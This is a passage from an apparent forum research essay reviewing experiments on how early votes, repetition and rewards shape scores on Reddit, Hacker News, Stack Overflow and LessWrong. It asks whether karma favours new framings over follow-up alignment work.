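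The researchers put some participants in an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds had the same songs, the same kind of visitors and download counts that started at zero, so they could become different only through what earlier visitors happened to choose.

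A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. In all eight worlds, popular songs also got a larger share of downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller share, than in the independent group. The researchers used a song's popularity in the independent group as the measure of its quality. By that measure, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did very well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

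In the first run of the experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. LessWrong's front page is closer to the second version, except that it also penalizes older posts.

If luck matters as much on LessWrong as it did in MusicLab, a single pair of posts is weak evidence of what readers prefer. A framing post with 200 karma and a correction with 30 might have ranked in the opposite order in another "world". Over many posts, this luck should average out, unless framing posts get the early votes more often. MusicLab can therefore help explain why some good follow-ups get little karma, but not why follow-ups as a group would get less than framing posts. It also can't show what happens to work that needs prior reading,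 since anyone can decide whether they like a song.

### One random vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of early votes on a live news discussion site. Comments were randomly given a single false upvote or downvote. A false upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Readers corrected the false downvotes. The effect of upvotes varied by topic and by whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies.

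Some LessWrong users vote to move a score towards a target. Readers who vote this way would correct both undeserved downvotes and undeserved upvotes. Muchnik's readers corrected the downvotes but added to the upvotes.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, a much larger discussion site, from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. It cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Another program did the same with the newest comment on a post that was rising fast. The researchers recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes.

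| Where | Effect of a random upvote on final score | Effect of a random downvote on final score |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in Muchnik's experiment | +25% | Readers corrected it |
| Reddit posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Reddit comments | No clear change in the average | −37.4% |

The two teams got nearly opposite results for comments, and differences between the sites may explain why. Muchnik's site listed comments by time, so a false vote changed a comment's visible score but not its position. Reddit ranks comments by votes and by default shows only the top 200, so in a long thread a single downvote could hide a comment from readers who might have voted it back up. Glenski and Weninger thought this probably explained the low scores, but they couldn't check because they hadn't recorded each comment's position in its thread.

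Muchnik's site also had a network of friends, which Reddit mostly lacked, and Muchnik's team voted as soon as a comment appeared. On Reddit, delaying the vote by up to an hour made little difference to its effect on posts but weakened its effect on comments.

Another problem is that Glenski and Weninger give the size of their Reddit comment sample as 128,316 in their introduction but 96,486 in their methods and their table of sample sizes. The difference, 31,830, is exactly the number of comments they downvoted, so the larger figure probably counts that group twice.

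The comment groups were also oddly uneven in size. If each comment had an equal chance of each treatment, every group should have had within a few hundred of 32,160 comments, but 35,704 got an upvote and only 28,952 got nothing. Something besides chance affected which group comments ended up in, or which ones stayed in the data. The 37.4% figure therefore deserves less trust than the results for posts, where the three groups were nearly equal. The finding that upvotes did nothing for comments also depends on the method. The average scores didn't differ significantly, but upvoted comments did better in tests that compared the whole distribution of scores.

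The results for posts are more relevant to LessWrong's front page. The average gain of 11% came mostly from a minority of posts, because more than half finished with a score of 2 or less. A random upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points. The researchers thought most of the gain came from added visibility, since most votes on Reddit are upvotes.

Results also varied between communities. When the researchers analysed 500 leading subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) separately, only 22% showed a significant effect of upvotes. Many of the others may have had too few posts to reveal an effect, but LessWrong still may not match the Reddit average. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) describes another Reddit experiment, in which Carman and colleagues inflated the upvotes of posts in political and non-political subreddits. Those posts also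 finished with more upvotes and more replies.

An early upvote with an effect of this size could explain only a small gap between framings and follow-ups. Suppose both kinds of post would average 40 points without an early upvote, and an early upvote adds 11%. If 80% of framing posts and 20% of follow-ups receive that upvote, the averages become 43.5 and 40.9, a difference of about 6%. But a strong upvote on LessWrong can be worth 10 points or more, and no known experiment has measured how many further votes it attracts.

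### When the better answer stays second

People also tend to choose whatever comes first in a list. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, using questions that have correct answers, such as how many dots are in a picture. A third of the about 1,800 people they hired online typed in their own guesses, and the others chose between two answers that the researchers had generated and ordered at random.

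People chose the first answer 52% of the time when they knew nothing about the order, and 59% of the time when it was labeled as the more popular one. The researchers had picked the "popular" answer at random, so the label carried no information.

The team then built a model in which some people guess at random, some take the first answer, and the rest choose whichever answer is closer to their own estimate. They used it to simulate a site that puts the answer chosen most often on top. A much better answer eventually reached the top, but when two answers were close in quality, a small early lead could keep the worse one there.

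A simplified calculation shows why. If we treat the 59% as an advantage of 9 percentage points for the top place, an answer that 55% of people would choose in a fair comparison gets only about 46% of choices when it is in second place, so it tends to stay there. An answer that 65% would choose gets about 56% and should move to the top.

If the same thing happens on LessWrong, a follow-up that is only slightly better than a popular framing post may stay below it, while a much better one should rise. The comparison is loose because participants in the experiment had to choose exactly one answer, whereas a forum reader can upvote both posts or neither. Participants also needed no special knowledge to compare two estimates, but readers often need it to judge a specialised correction.

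Burghardt and colleagues also designed a ranking method that uses their model to estimate which answer is better after correcting for each answer's position. In their simulations, the method did at least as well as ranking by popularity or by the most recent choice.

### A first comment on LessWrong

In 2012 a LessWrong user noticed that the first comment on an unusually large share of the site's top posts began with "Upvoted", and suspected that these comments attracted votes. Someone else objected that the posts might have been good enough to make people announce their upvotes. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern tried to settle the question with an experiment randomized by coin flip.

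After publishing a post, Gwern used a second account to leave a comment that said either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", depending on a coin flip, and gave a stock reason. The second account didn't vote. He invited other frequent authors to do the same with their own posts and recorded each post's karma after 30 days.

The data cover 17 posts. The eight with a positive first comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. Much of this gap comes from one post with 120 karma. Without it, the positive group's average falls to 33. If the comments had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in nine with that post included (p = 0.11) and one time in five without it (p = 0.20), according to a test that makes few assumptions about how karma is distributed.

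Gwern also tried a statistical model that made the effect look almost certain. The model assumes that karma points arrive independently, so the variance of the scores should roughly equal their mean. In the positive group the variance was about 29 times the mean, so the apparent certainty means very little. Gwern warned that he had few data points and that the scores didn't fit the normal distribution his main analysis assumed. He still took the results as some evidence of an effect, but doubted that a difference of about 10 points would have important consequences.

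He also had no posts without a planted comment for comparison, so even if the gap is real, praise may have raised karma, criticism may have lowered it, or both.

Some of the stock reasons were about novelty, so a post's first comment might, at random, call it "rather obvious" or "not at all obvious". Gwern rotated these reasons with others about mathematics, anecdotes and citations, and 17 posts are far too few to analyse them separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much LessWrong readers care about originality.

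A convincing version would have to be much larger. Karma in Gwern's sample had a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 28. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 1,000 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an 11% effect like the one on Reddit. That is roughly four months of all LessWrong posts at the early 2026 rate.

An experiment on Facebook suggests that critical comments can attract attention. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, randomly varied the comments under a racial justice organisation's posts, which reached around a million users. Compared with no comments, opposing comments increased reactions, further comments and link clicks by 15–43%. Supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, though, similar opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation and made people's attitudes less progressive.

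This needn't contradict Gwern's result, since a critical comment could bring a post more attention while lowering readers' opinion of it. On LessWrong, those two effects would change karma in opposite directions. A correction in the comments might bring more readers to the framing post it criticises, but the evidence here comes from a political dispute on Facebook, which is a poor guide to how people read a technical objection.

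### What authors write after a reward

Critics of the forums also worry that karma changes what people write. *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022), by Burtch, He, Hong and Lee, reports the most relevant experiment. Over two months, the researchers anonymously gave Reddit Gold, a paid award that users could give each other, to posts by 905 randomly chosen users. The recipients then wrote longer posts and posted more often, especially if they were new to the community. An earlier version of the study, *Peer Awards Increase User Content Generation but Reduce Content Novelty* (2019), reported that an award made recipients 6.6% more likely to post again.

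The new posts were also more like the recipients' earlier posts, particularly the one that had won the award. According to an early abstract, *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), this held for three computer measures of text similarity.

The researchers first called awards a "double-edged sword" because awards led people to write more but made their writing less novel. By 2022 the researchers were more positive. Newcomers responded most strongly to awards and generally write more novel posts than established members, so the community still gained a larger volume of fairly novel writing.

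This finding could support the critics or undermine them. A writer who gets a lot of karma for naming a new concept might go on to name other new concepts, as the critics fear, or might spend the next year on follow-up work that develops the first one. The similarity measures compare the words in two posts, so they would pick up follow-up work more readily, because posts about the same concept share more vocabulary. They can't detect that two essays on unrelated subjects both introduce a new framing.

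An experiment on a site for sharing digital art had the opposite result. In *Novelty in Content Creation*, Huang, Kaul and Narayanan randomly varied the attention and recognition that users' work received, and used image recognition software to measure how much their later work differed. Artists who got an award then made more novel work, compared with both the winning piece and their earlier work. The two experiments differed in the kind of award and the kind of work, and either difference could explain the opposite results. This experiment's treatment may be more like curation on LessWrong than an anonymous award is, because it varied attention as well as recognition.

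The effect on how much people write is also uncertain. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards between April 2025 and January 2026. Each award came from an account that looked like either a person's or a bot's. A short message with the award either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. Recipients did not post more over the next 12 hours than users who got nothing, and those told by an apparent bot that they had won a lottery posted less.

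Oda and colleagues suggested several reasons why they didn't reproduce the earlier result. Their awards came from a named account and included a message, which recipients may have read as an invitation to chat, and Reddit had overhauled its award system in the meantime. They also divided 2,442 users among nine groups, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Their result is at least a reason not to assume that what worked on Reddit before the overhaul would work on another site today.

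Upvotes are closer to karma than paid awards are. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of upvotes on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Between June and October 2022, the researchers gave zero, one or two anonymous upvotes to new questions by 22,856 users. The table shows what share of those users posted again within four weeks.

| Later activity | No added upvote | One or two added upvotes | Relative increase |
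|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |

A second upvote had no further effect. After twelve weeks, the effect on answering questions was still significant, but the effect on asking them was not. Wachs and colleagues attributed much of the increase in answering to visibility. An upvote made a question easier to find and so more likely to get an answer, and getting help seems to have encouraged the asker to answer other people's questions.

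Answering a stranger's question is the closest thing in these experiments to follow-up work, because it contributes to a problem that somebody else has raised. Rewarding people for their own questions led them to answer more, so a reward for one kind of contribution doesn't necessarily crowd out another. Wachs and colleagues also describe an independent experiment on the same site that gave random upvotes to answers instead. The recipients answered 15% more but didn't ask more questions. That fits the critics' view better, because the upvotes increased only the kind of contribution they rewarded.

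The effects may be smaller for established alignment researchers. The median user in the sample had 15 reputation points and gained 10 from a single upvote, whereas someone with thousands of karma on LessWrong would hardly notice one more vote. But first-time posters responded no differently from experienced ones, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the effect.

The results also fit what writers like Byrnes say about ignoring karma. An upvote raised the share of people who asked or answered by only about two percentage points, so most people would have acted the same way without it.

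Larger rewards are harder to study because researchers can't easily give a random post hundreds of upvotes. Lambert and colleagues instead did an observational study of 11 million Reddit posts from a four-month period. They matched users whose posts had received many upvotes or Reddit Gold with similar users whose posts hadn't. The rewarded users then posted 2% more often, and their later posts scored 57% higher. Matching can't rule out that these users were already improving or becoming better known. The scores also don't show whether the later posts introduced ideas or tested them.

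An experimenter would have to compare framing posts with follow-ups directly to test the criticism. Random votes measure how much a site amplifies early luck, which could help a replication as easily as a new concept. LessWrong's team could use the site's recommender, which already chooses posts for individual readers, to show framing posts and follow-ups on similar topics to randomly chosen readers, and then compare the share who upvoted each kind. About 6,700 readers for each kind would be enough to tell an upvote rate of 4% from one of 5%, provided that they were spread over many posts so that a few unusual ones didn't decide the result.

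## Repetition, novelty and quality in Reddit and Hacker News data

No known experiment has varied the novelty of forum posts, but users of Reddit and Hacker News often repeat each other, posting the same image many times or copying phrases from the previous day's most popular titles. Researchers have used millions of these posts to study how voters treat repetition and how closely scores follow what voters like.

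### Votes under equal exposure

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, tried to separate how much readers liked a post from how many saw it. For two weeks in 2014, he recorded the votes and position of stories on Hacker News and five large subreddits every ten minutes. He excluded posts that mainly invited discussion, because their value depends on the comments.

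Stoddard could see votes, but not how many people had looked at a story and moved on. He therefore adapted a model from research on search advertising, which in its simplest form says:

expected votes in ten minutes = visibility of the position × quality of the story

Each story passes through several positions, and each position holds many different stories, so the model can estimate the effect of position separately from the quality of the story. Suppose a low position gets a quarter of the views of the top one. A story that collects 8 votes there has a higher estimated quality than one that collects 20 at the top, because it would have collected about 32 at the top.

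The full model adds two more influences:

votes ~ Poisson(exp(p + q + a × age + s × log(score)))

Here p is the effect of the position and q is the effect of the story itself. The last two terms account for a story getting stale and for people reacting to the score they see. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, such as votes in a ten-minute period.

Quality in this model is the score a story would get if readers saw all stories in random order with the scores hidden. To test the method, Stoddard used downloads in the eight "worlds" of the MusicLab song experiment to predict downloads in the group that saw no download counts. The predictions were about 10% too low but explained 80% of the variation between songs.

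He then compared estimated quality with final scores and with estimated views. A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Site or subreddit | Quality and score | Quality and views |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| r/pics | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| r/news | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 0.70 |

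Few mediocre stories became big hits and few excellent ones scored low, although stories of similar quality could get very different scores. Quality and score agree partly because Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score.

The results also leave out most submissions. Users submitted about 5,000 stories to Hacker News during the two weeks, and only about 1,500 entered the main ranking. Stoddard analysed the 750 that remained after further filtering. He suggested that many stories disappear almost at once, whatever their quality, and that votes are a good guide to quality only among the rest.

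Stoddard compared stories that entered the ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Whether such a story started on the first page was a matter of luck, because it depended on which other stories were in the ranking at the time. Those that started there finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page. If follow-up posts on LessWrong tend to disappear in their first hours, a study like this would miss most of them.

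Stoddard's "quality" also reflects what readers prefer, rather than whether a story is true or useful. If readers prefer a new concept to a careful test of an old one, the new concept has higher quality by his definition. So even a perfect correlation between quality and karma would be compatible with LessWrong's readers preferring framing posts. It would be evidence only against the claim that framing posts owe their karma to extra exposure.

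The method could be useful on LessWrong for the same reason. The site's team could estimate the quality of framing posts and follow-ups and see which kind readers would upvote more if both had equal exposure. They would have to count voters instead of points. Data from before LessWrong began personalising the front page would work better, because the model assumes that everyone sees roughly the same list.

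### Reposts and new titles

Eric Gilbert, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, studied image links that became popular on Reddit. In 52% of cases, a different user had already posted the same link and it had not become popular, according to Nieman Lab's *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013).

Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, found that 52% of all posts from August 2014 had a score of 1 or less. Gilbert's figure is also 52%, but it is a share of the hits, while Olson's is a share of all posts and includes some that readers saw and voted down.

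Gilbert's figure shows that many popular images weren't new to the site. It doesn't show that reposts do better than originals, since that depends on what share of all submissions are reposts. Reddit's general manager told Nieman Lab that it wasn't necessarily bad for something to catch on at the third attempt, and that truly remarkable material had no trouble. Stoddard found that popular material often did need more than one attempt. Among videos that eventually scored well on r/videos in 2012 and had more than a million views on YouTube, only 59% scored well the first time they were submitted.

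An essay is normally posted only once on LessWrong, because people don't repost other users' essays under their own names. But a writer can present an old idea under a new name, perhaps because they searched for an earlier version and didn't find it. Some framing posts may therefore resemble old images reposted with new titles.

Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *What's in a name?*, studied how new titles affect the reception of resubmitted images. They collected 132,307 Reddit submissions of 16,736 images, so each image appeared about eight times on average. They compared each submission's score with the average for the same subreddit at the same time of day, and modelled how much of the difference came from the image, its history and its title.

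On average, an image did worse each time someone reposted it. The penalty was larger if the earlier submission had done well, especially in the same subreddit or a very large one, and it faded over time. Reposts can do worse on average and still make up half of the hits partly because an image that nobody noticed the first time carries little penalty.

If LessWrong readers behave the same way, restating a famous idea should get less karma than restating a forgotten one. The effect on corrections is less clear, because readers who know the original may feel they have seen the subject before, but they are also better able to judge the correction.

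Titles had a smaller effect than the image and its history. Lakkaraju and colleagues could explain about 56% of the variation in success without the title and 64% with it. The title alone explained 14%. Titles that shared most of their words with an earlier title for the same image did badly, but an original title did not by itself predict success. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, lists a novel title among the things that improve a submission's chances, but there is stronger evidence that copying a title hurts them.

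In most of the large subreddits studied, titles also did best with a moderate amount of the community's own vocabulary, enough to show that the post belonged but not so much that it looked like everything else. In r/atheism and r/gaming, titles did better the more of this vocabulary they used.

The researchers then tested their model on Reddit by posting 85 images twice, once with a title the model rated highly and once with a title it rated poorly. The "good" titles earned 10,959 points in total and the "bad" ones 3,438. However, the two copies of each image went to different subreddits, and two of the well-titled ones reached Reddit's front page, so a few very popular posts may account for much of the gap.

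*The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) compared different titles that Reddit users gave to YouTube videos. Informative titles with a varied vocabulary and some emotional appeal did better across many subreddits. Writers can therefore help a post with a good title without promising anything new. This should encourage people who write follow-ups, who can give a replication an informative title more easily than they can make it original.

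### What happens after a phrase becomes popular

*Popularity Spikes Hurt the Future Implementations of Protomemes* (Coscia, 2017) is the study closest to a test of novelty. Coscia examined what happens to a catchphrase after a post that uses it becomes very popular, using 22.3 million Reddit posts from April 2012 to April 2013 and 1.19 million Hacker News posts from January 2010 to May 2014.

Coscia defined a "protomeme" as a combination of two or more words that people used often and regularly in titles. He reduced words to their stems and dropped common ones such as "the". He found between 2,731 and 5,585 protomemes on Reddit and between 817 and 2,538 on Hacker News, depending on how strict he made the test for regular use.

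He couldn't see exactly which posts had been on the front page, so he used each day's highest-scoring posts, starting with the top 25 on Reddit and the top 30 on Hacker News. He then looked at posts from the following day that used the same phrase.

| Change on the day after a phrase reached the front page | Reddit | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts using the phrase | +15% | +8% |
| Median score of those posts | about −10% | about −23% |

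The score estimates control for each phrase's usual popularity and its score on the previous day. Any phrase tends to score lower the day after an unusually good one, so Coscia checked whether this could explain the effect by generating random scores with the same average and spread for each phrase. The effect disappeared in the random data.

He argued that the imitations compete with each other for the same attention. Alternatively, people who hurry to copy a popular title may write worse posts. The data don't show which explanation is right, but in either case most of the people who copied a hit gained nothing from it.

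On Reddit, however, the following day's best post using the phrase did better than usual. This could be partly because the best of 115 posts tends to beat the best of 100. Coscia thought the successful posts used the phrase in an unusual way, and he devised a measure called canonicity to test this.

For each word in a post's title, he calculated the share of posts with the same phrase that also contained that word. The post's canonicity is the average of these shares. For example, if the phrase is "climate change" and the title is "Climate change report", the first two words each count as 1 because every post with the phrase contains them. If "report" appears in 30% of those posts, it counts as 0.3, and the title's canonicity is (1 + 1 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.77. If another title adds three words to the phrase that each appear in only 1% of those posts, its canonicity is (1 + 1 + 0.03) / 5,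 or about 0.41.

On Reddit, posts with high canonicity were less likely to be among the day's top 5%. Going from 0 to 1 on the scale roughly halved the odds, so the first example title would have odds about 22% lower than the second. Among posts that reached the top 5%, the more conventional ones also tended to score lower, but among the other 95% they tended to score higher. Unusual titles were therefore a gamble, and Coscia compared them to genetic mutations, most of which are useless or harmful.

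Title length may explain part of Coscia's result, since every extra uncommon word lowers canonicity. In *The Influence of Text Variation*, longer titles were among the features associated with more engagement, so the result may partly reflect that readers prefer informative titles rather than unusual ones.

On Hacker News, canonicity made no detectable difference to a post's chance of reaching the top 5%. Coscia had expected this, because people use the site mainly for professional purposes and he thought they were less prone to fads. LessWrong's readers are probably more like Hacker News users than like people who post jokes on Reddit. If so, his results suggest that they would tire of a popular phrase but wouldn't reward an unusual use of it more. This is a guess from a single study, and *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) notes in its review of work on Hacker News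 that few others exist.

The first reason to be careful about applying this to alignment posts is that Coscia's method compares title phrases rather than ideas. It would count a rebuttal of *Simulators* and an imitation of it as repetition if both used its title phrase. It would also miss a follow-up that tested the same idea without using the phrase, even though readers would recognise the connection.

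Second, most of the extra posts in Coscia's data probably came from people trying to repeat somebody else's success. A correction takes longer and usually appears weeks or months later, when fewer people are competing to use the phrase. The 23% drop on Hacker News could therefore apply to a rushed post about this week's popular concept, but it is weak evidence about a replication that took two months.

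Coscia's selection rule also effectively excluded new terms. A phrase had to appear on a large share of the days in the period, such as 91%, so one coined halfway through would not have qualified. He measured new uses of established phrases, while the criticism of LessWrong is about the first appearance of new ones.

LessWrong is also too small for this kind of analysis. It gets about 18 posts a day, so a phrase in 0.4% of titles, one of the levels Coscia used for Reddit, would appear about once every two weeks. A researcher would have to compare months instead of days, and many other things change over months. A few strong votes could also move the median for so few posts.

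### Replies and other people's work

Many corrections on LessWrong are comments, so it also matters what kind of comment voters like. In *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017) analysed about 582,000 comments from 11 subreddits, comparing those in the top tenth by score with those in the bottom half.

Comments that were close in subject to the original post scored higher in all 11 subreddits, and this was the only feature with the same effect everywhere. The researchers measured closeness by comparing the rarest words in the comment with those in the post. They treated a close match as a sign that the comment added little new information, so this result might seem to show that voters dislike novelty.

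In expert communities such as r/science, however, high-scoring comments used less of the community's stock vocabulary. Horne and colleagues thought that voters there valued new information over familiar jokes. The two results are compatible if voters like comments that stay on topic but add something new. A good correction does both, so these results don't suggest that readers of a specialised forum would score one lower for replying to somebody else's work.

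Horne and colleagues also found that a commenter's past success in a subreddit had little effect on the score of a new comment. Users with a badge next to their name, which marks expertise in some subreddits, often had the top comment. If LessWrong is similar, a commenter's fame may have little effect on the score of a correction they post in the comments.

*The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of 100 subreddits, found that broad posts that invited discussion were more likely to score in the top quarter. This fits the argument that karma favours posts more people can judge. A framing post about how to think of language models is usually broader than a test of one claim about them, but a broad question about an old idea should benefit just as much from its breadth.

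The newest evidence suggests that visible popularity might lead people to build on existing work. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues asked 1,008 people to edit small black-and-white images. Each participant saw the 12 latest images in a series, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the series. Their goal was to make an image that later participants would choose. In half of the 128 series, participants could also see how often earlier participants had chosen each image.

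When people could see these counts, they tended to choose images that were already popular, and the images in a series became more alike. They also made smaller changes, with 16% lower odds of turning an image into something fundamentally different and 18% higher odds of expanding an existing pattern.

People who could see what was popular expanded patterns more. If expanding a pattern is like extending an old framing and making a different image is like proposing a new one, this is the opposite of what critics of karma would expect. The result fits Coscia's finding that more people used the same phrase on the day after a hit.

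The series with visible counts, where the changes were smaller, also produced images that other people rated as less creative and less attractive for the first 48 rounds. In the last 12 rounds the difference shrank and may have reversed, though the data were too noisy to be sure. Gautheron and colleagues suggested that large changes help while the images are still poor, and that small ones do less damage once the images are good. By that reasoning, a young field would lose more than a mature one if everybody extended whatever was already popular.

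The comparison is limited because participants had to start from an existing image and could change less than a tenth of it, so nobody could propose something entirely new. An image also can't be wrong in the way that a claim about AI can, so no edit was equivalent to a failed replication or a refutation.

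## Karma by kind of post on LessWrong

Anyone can download LessWrong's karma scores, but few people have compared them across kinds of post, and no known analysis separates new framings from follow-up work. The closest is a forum user's regression from October 2025, which compares posts by topic.

### The same posts on two forums

The user collected 189 posts that their authors had shared on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum between 6 March and 29 September 2025. The user sorted them into six groups and treated a post's score on the Effective Altruism Forum as a rough measure of its quality. For each group, the model is:

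LessWrong karma = slope × Effective Altruism Forum karma

| Group | Posts | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety: risks and hypothetical scenarios | 71 | 1.50 |
| AI safety: facts and news | 32 | 0.80 |
| AI safety: practical | 31 | 0.97 |
| Choosing between causes | 24 | 0.42 |
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 1.61 |
| Other causes, such as animal welfare | 11 | 0.34 |

We would therefore expect a post about AI risks with 100 points on the Effective Altruism Forum to have about 150 on LessWrong, and a news post with the same score there to have about 80.

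The steep slope for the first AI group doesn't clearly support the critics, because the group includes follow-up work as well as framing posts that speculate about risks and the future. It contains every AI safety post that was neither news nor practical (the practical posts were mostly job adverts, calls for applications and advice). One of the user's examples from this group, which has the steepest slope of the AI groups, is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a follow-up post that criticises the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop.

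The method would also miss any preference for novelty that readers of the two forums share. If a framing post got 100 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and 150 on LessWrong, and a replication got 20 and 30, both posts would fit a slope of 1.5 exactly, even though readers on both sites gave the framing post five times as many points.

A single post may explain most of the gap between the risk posts and the news posts. An announcement by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of its video about *AI 2027* got 243 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and 54 on LessWrong. In this kind of regression, a post's influence on the slope grows with the square of its Effective Altruism Forum score, so the announcement counted as much as 37 posts with 40 points each on that forum. The user reported that without it, news posts gained karma at about the same rate as posts on rationality.

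The user also assumed that a post with no karma on one forum would have none on the other, which can make a fixed advantage look like a steep slope. If every post about risks got 20 points on LessWrong for its topic, plus 0.8 points for each point on the other forum, posts with 30 points there would have 44 on LessWrong, and the estimated slope would be nearly 1.5 instead of 0.8.

The model's adjusted R², a measure of how much of the variation it explains, is 0.594, but the user warned against relying on this figure. The model has no constant term, and in that case statistical software usually measures variation from zero instead of from the average. The user's other statistics match that method. By that method, guessing 50 for posts that all scored between 40 and 60 would count as explaining over 90% of the variation. The sample also leaves out technical alignment work posted only on LessWrong,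 which probably includes most replications.

### More posts for the same front page

*So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by a LessWrong moderator, reports that in 2021 none of the site's core tags (broad labels such as "AI" and "Rationality") covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose steeply while other topics stayed about level, and AI posts often filled almost the whole front page. AI's share was even larger among posts with higher karma, so AI posts were more likely than others to score well. The moderator linked the growth to two alarming posts by Yudkowsky, new AI releases, and programmes that had recruited more people into alignment research.

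There seems to be no published count of the AI share since 2022, but there are newer figures for the whole site. In December 2025, LessWrong's team reported that new content had more than tripled, although much of it broke the rules on AI-written text. The site had 748 posts in November 2025. About 212 came from participants in Inkhaven, a residency where 41 writers had to publish every day for a month. The other posts, roughly 536, average about 18 a day, the same rate as in February 2026.

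If 18 posts a day shared the front page's 15 rows equally, each would stay up for 20 hours. At November's rate of 25 posts a day, each would stay up for about 14 hours. For logged-in readers, these times are roughly half as long because the recommender fills half the list. This crowding hurts any post that collects votes slowly, including follow-ups that require prior reading. But because alignment research has grown, more readers can judge these follow-ups.

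Alignment posts also compete with rationality and "world modeling" posts, which the site boosts by default. The boost was worth 10 karma when the team introduced it in January 2023. It puts alignment posts with low karma at the greatest disadvantage. With the Hacker News exponent of 0.8, a rationality post with 12 karma would score 68% higher than an alignment post of the same age and karma. If both posts had 60 karma, the difference would be only 13%.

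It could also favour framings directly. An essay on how to think about AI might carry both the "AI" and "Rationality" tags and receive the extra points, while a replication of an interpretability result probably wouldn't. Anyone could check this from the public tags. In the 2022 post, the moderator was wary of encouraging rationality posts in general because many were ungrounded and "insight-porn-ish".

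One reader replied to that post that there was so much AI content that he read almost none of it. The posts he skimmed usually looked like things he had already thought about. Most posts didn't cite earlier work, so he couldn't tell whether the author had something new to add, was explaining an old idea better or had unknowingly reinvented it, and he normally gave up. He suggested that authors say what they were building on and what was new.

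A reader like this would skip a follow-up that didn't explain its contribution, even one he would have valued. Another participant in the discussion had considered a standard format for alignment posts, similar to the sections of a scientific paper, but thought it would be hard to design one that improved posts enough to justify the extra work.

### What a point was worth in different years

A framing post is always older than its follow-up work, so comparing their scores means comparing karma from different dates. Average scores seem to have been stable before LessWrong had weighted votes. One user's charts of the old discussion section show fewer posts and less total karma each month after 2011, but fairly steady average karma per post.

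Weighted votes make karma inflation possible. Ten weak upvotes from readers with 100 karma apiece add a total of 10 points to a post. Once those readers have 1,000 karma apiece, the same ten votes add 20 points. A commenter on graphs of LessWrong's history attributed a shift in them mostly to heavier votes and to changes in the automatic vote authors give their own work.

The Effective Altruism Forum provides clearer evidence. A user who analysed its posts up to March 2021 found that average karma had risen for years and then levelled off. A commenter attributed a sharp rise around December 2018 to the introduction of weighted votes. Older posts gained from the change too, because readers went back and voted on them. The commenter recalled that one of their own posts from 2015 had stayed at about 10 points for most of its life, then climbed to 59 in roughly the two years before the analysis.

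Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *How much karma will the top LessWrong post in 2020 have?* Their combined forecast was 265, and the answer was 310. This gives a baseline for later years, but a higher top score wouldn't prove that each vote had come to count for more, since the site may have had more readers. According to LessWrong's team, almost twice as many people visited in 2025 as in previous years.

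Karma inflation raises the scores of recent posts, which favors follow-ups over the framings they build on. But the framings are older and have had more time to collect votes. A fair comparison would take each post's score at the same age, such as 30 days, and measure it against other posts from the same month.

The user who studied the Effective Altruism Forum did the second of these by dividing each post's karma by the average for its month. By that measure, the best-received post was from 2014. A commenter pointed out that the spread of scores may also change over time. In a month with an average of 30, a post with 60 points is exceptional if most posts score between 20 and 40, but not if scores of 60 are common. Another commenter noted that the method still gives old posts full credit for votes they received years later.

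### Length, fame and quality

The relationship between length and karma seems to depend on the author. *Should you write longer comments?* compared the length of LessWrong comments with their upvotes. For Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, two of the site's best-known writers, average upvotes rose almost linearly with comment length. For the top ten contributors of the previous month, they rose only slightly. Someone who examined the data for Yudkowsky and Alexander warned that the two weren't typical members and that the data had no dates. A study of framings and follow-ups would therefore need to let the effect of length vary between authors.

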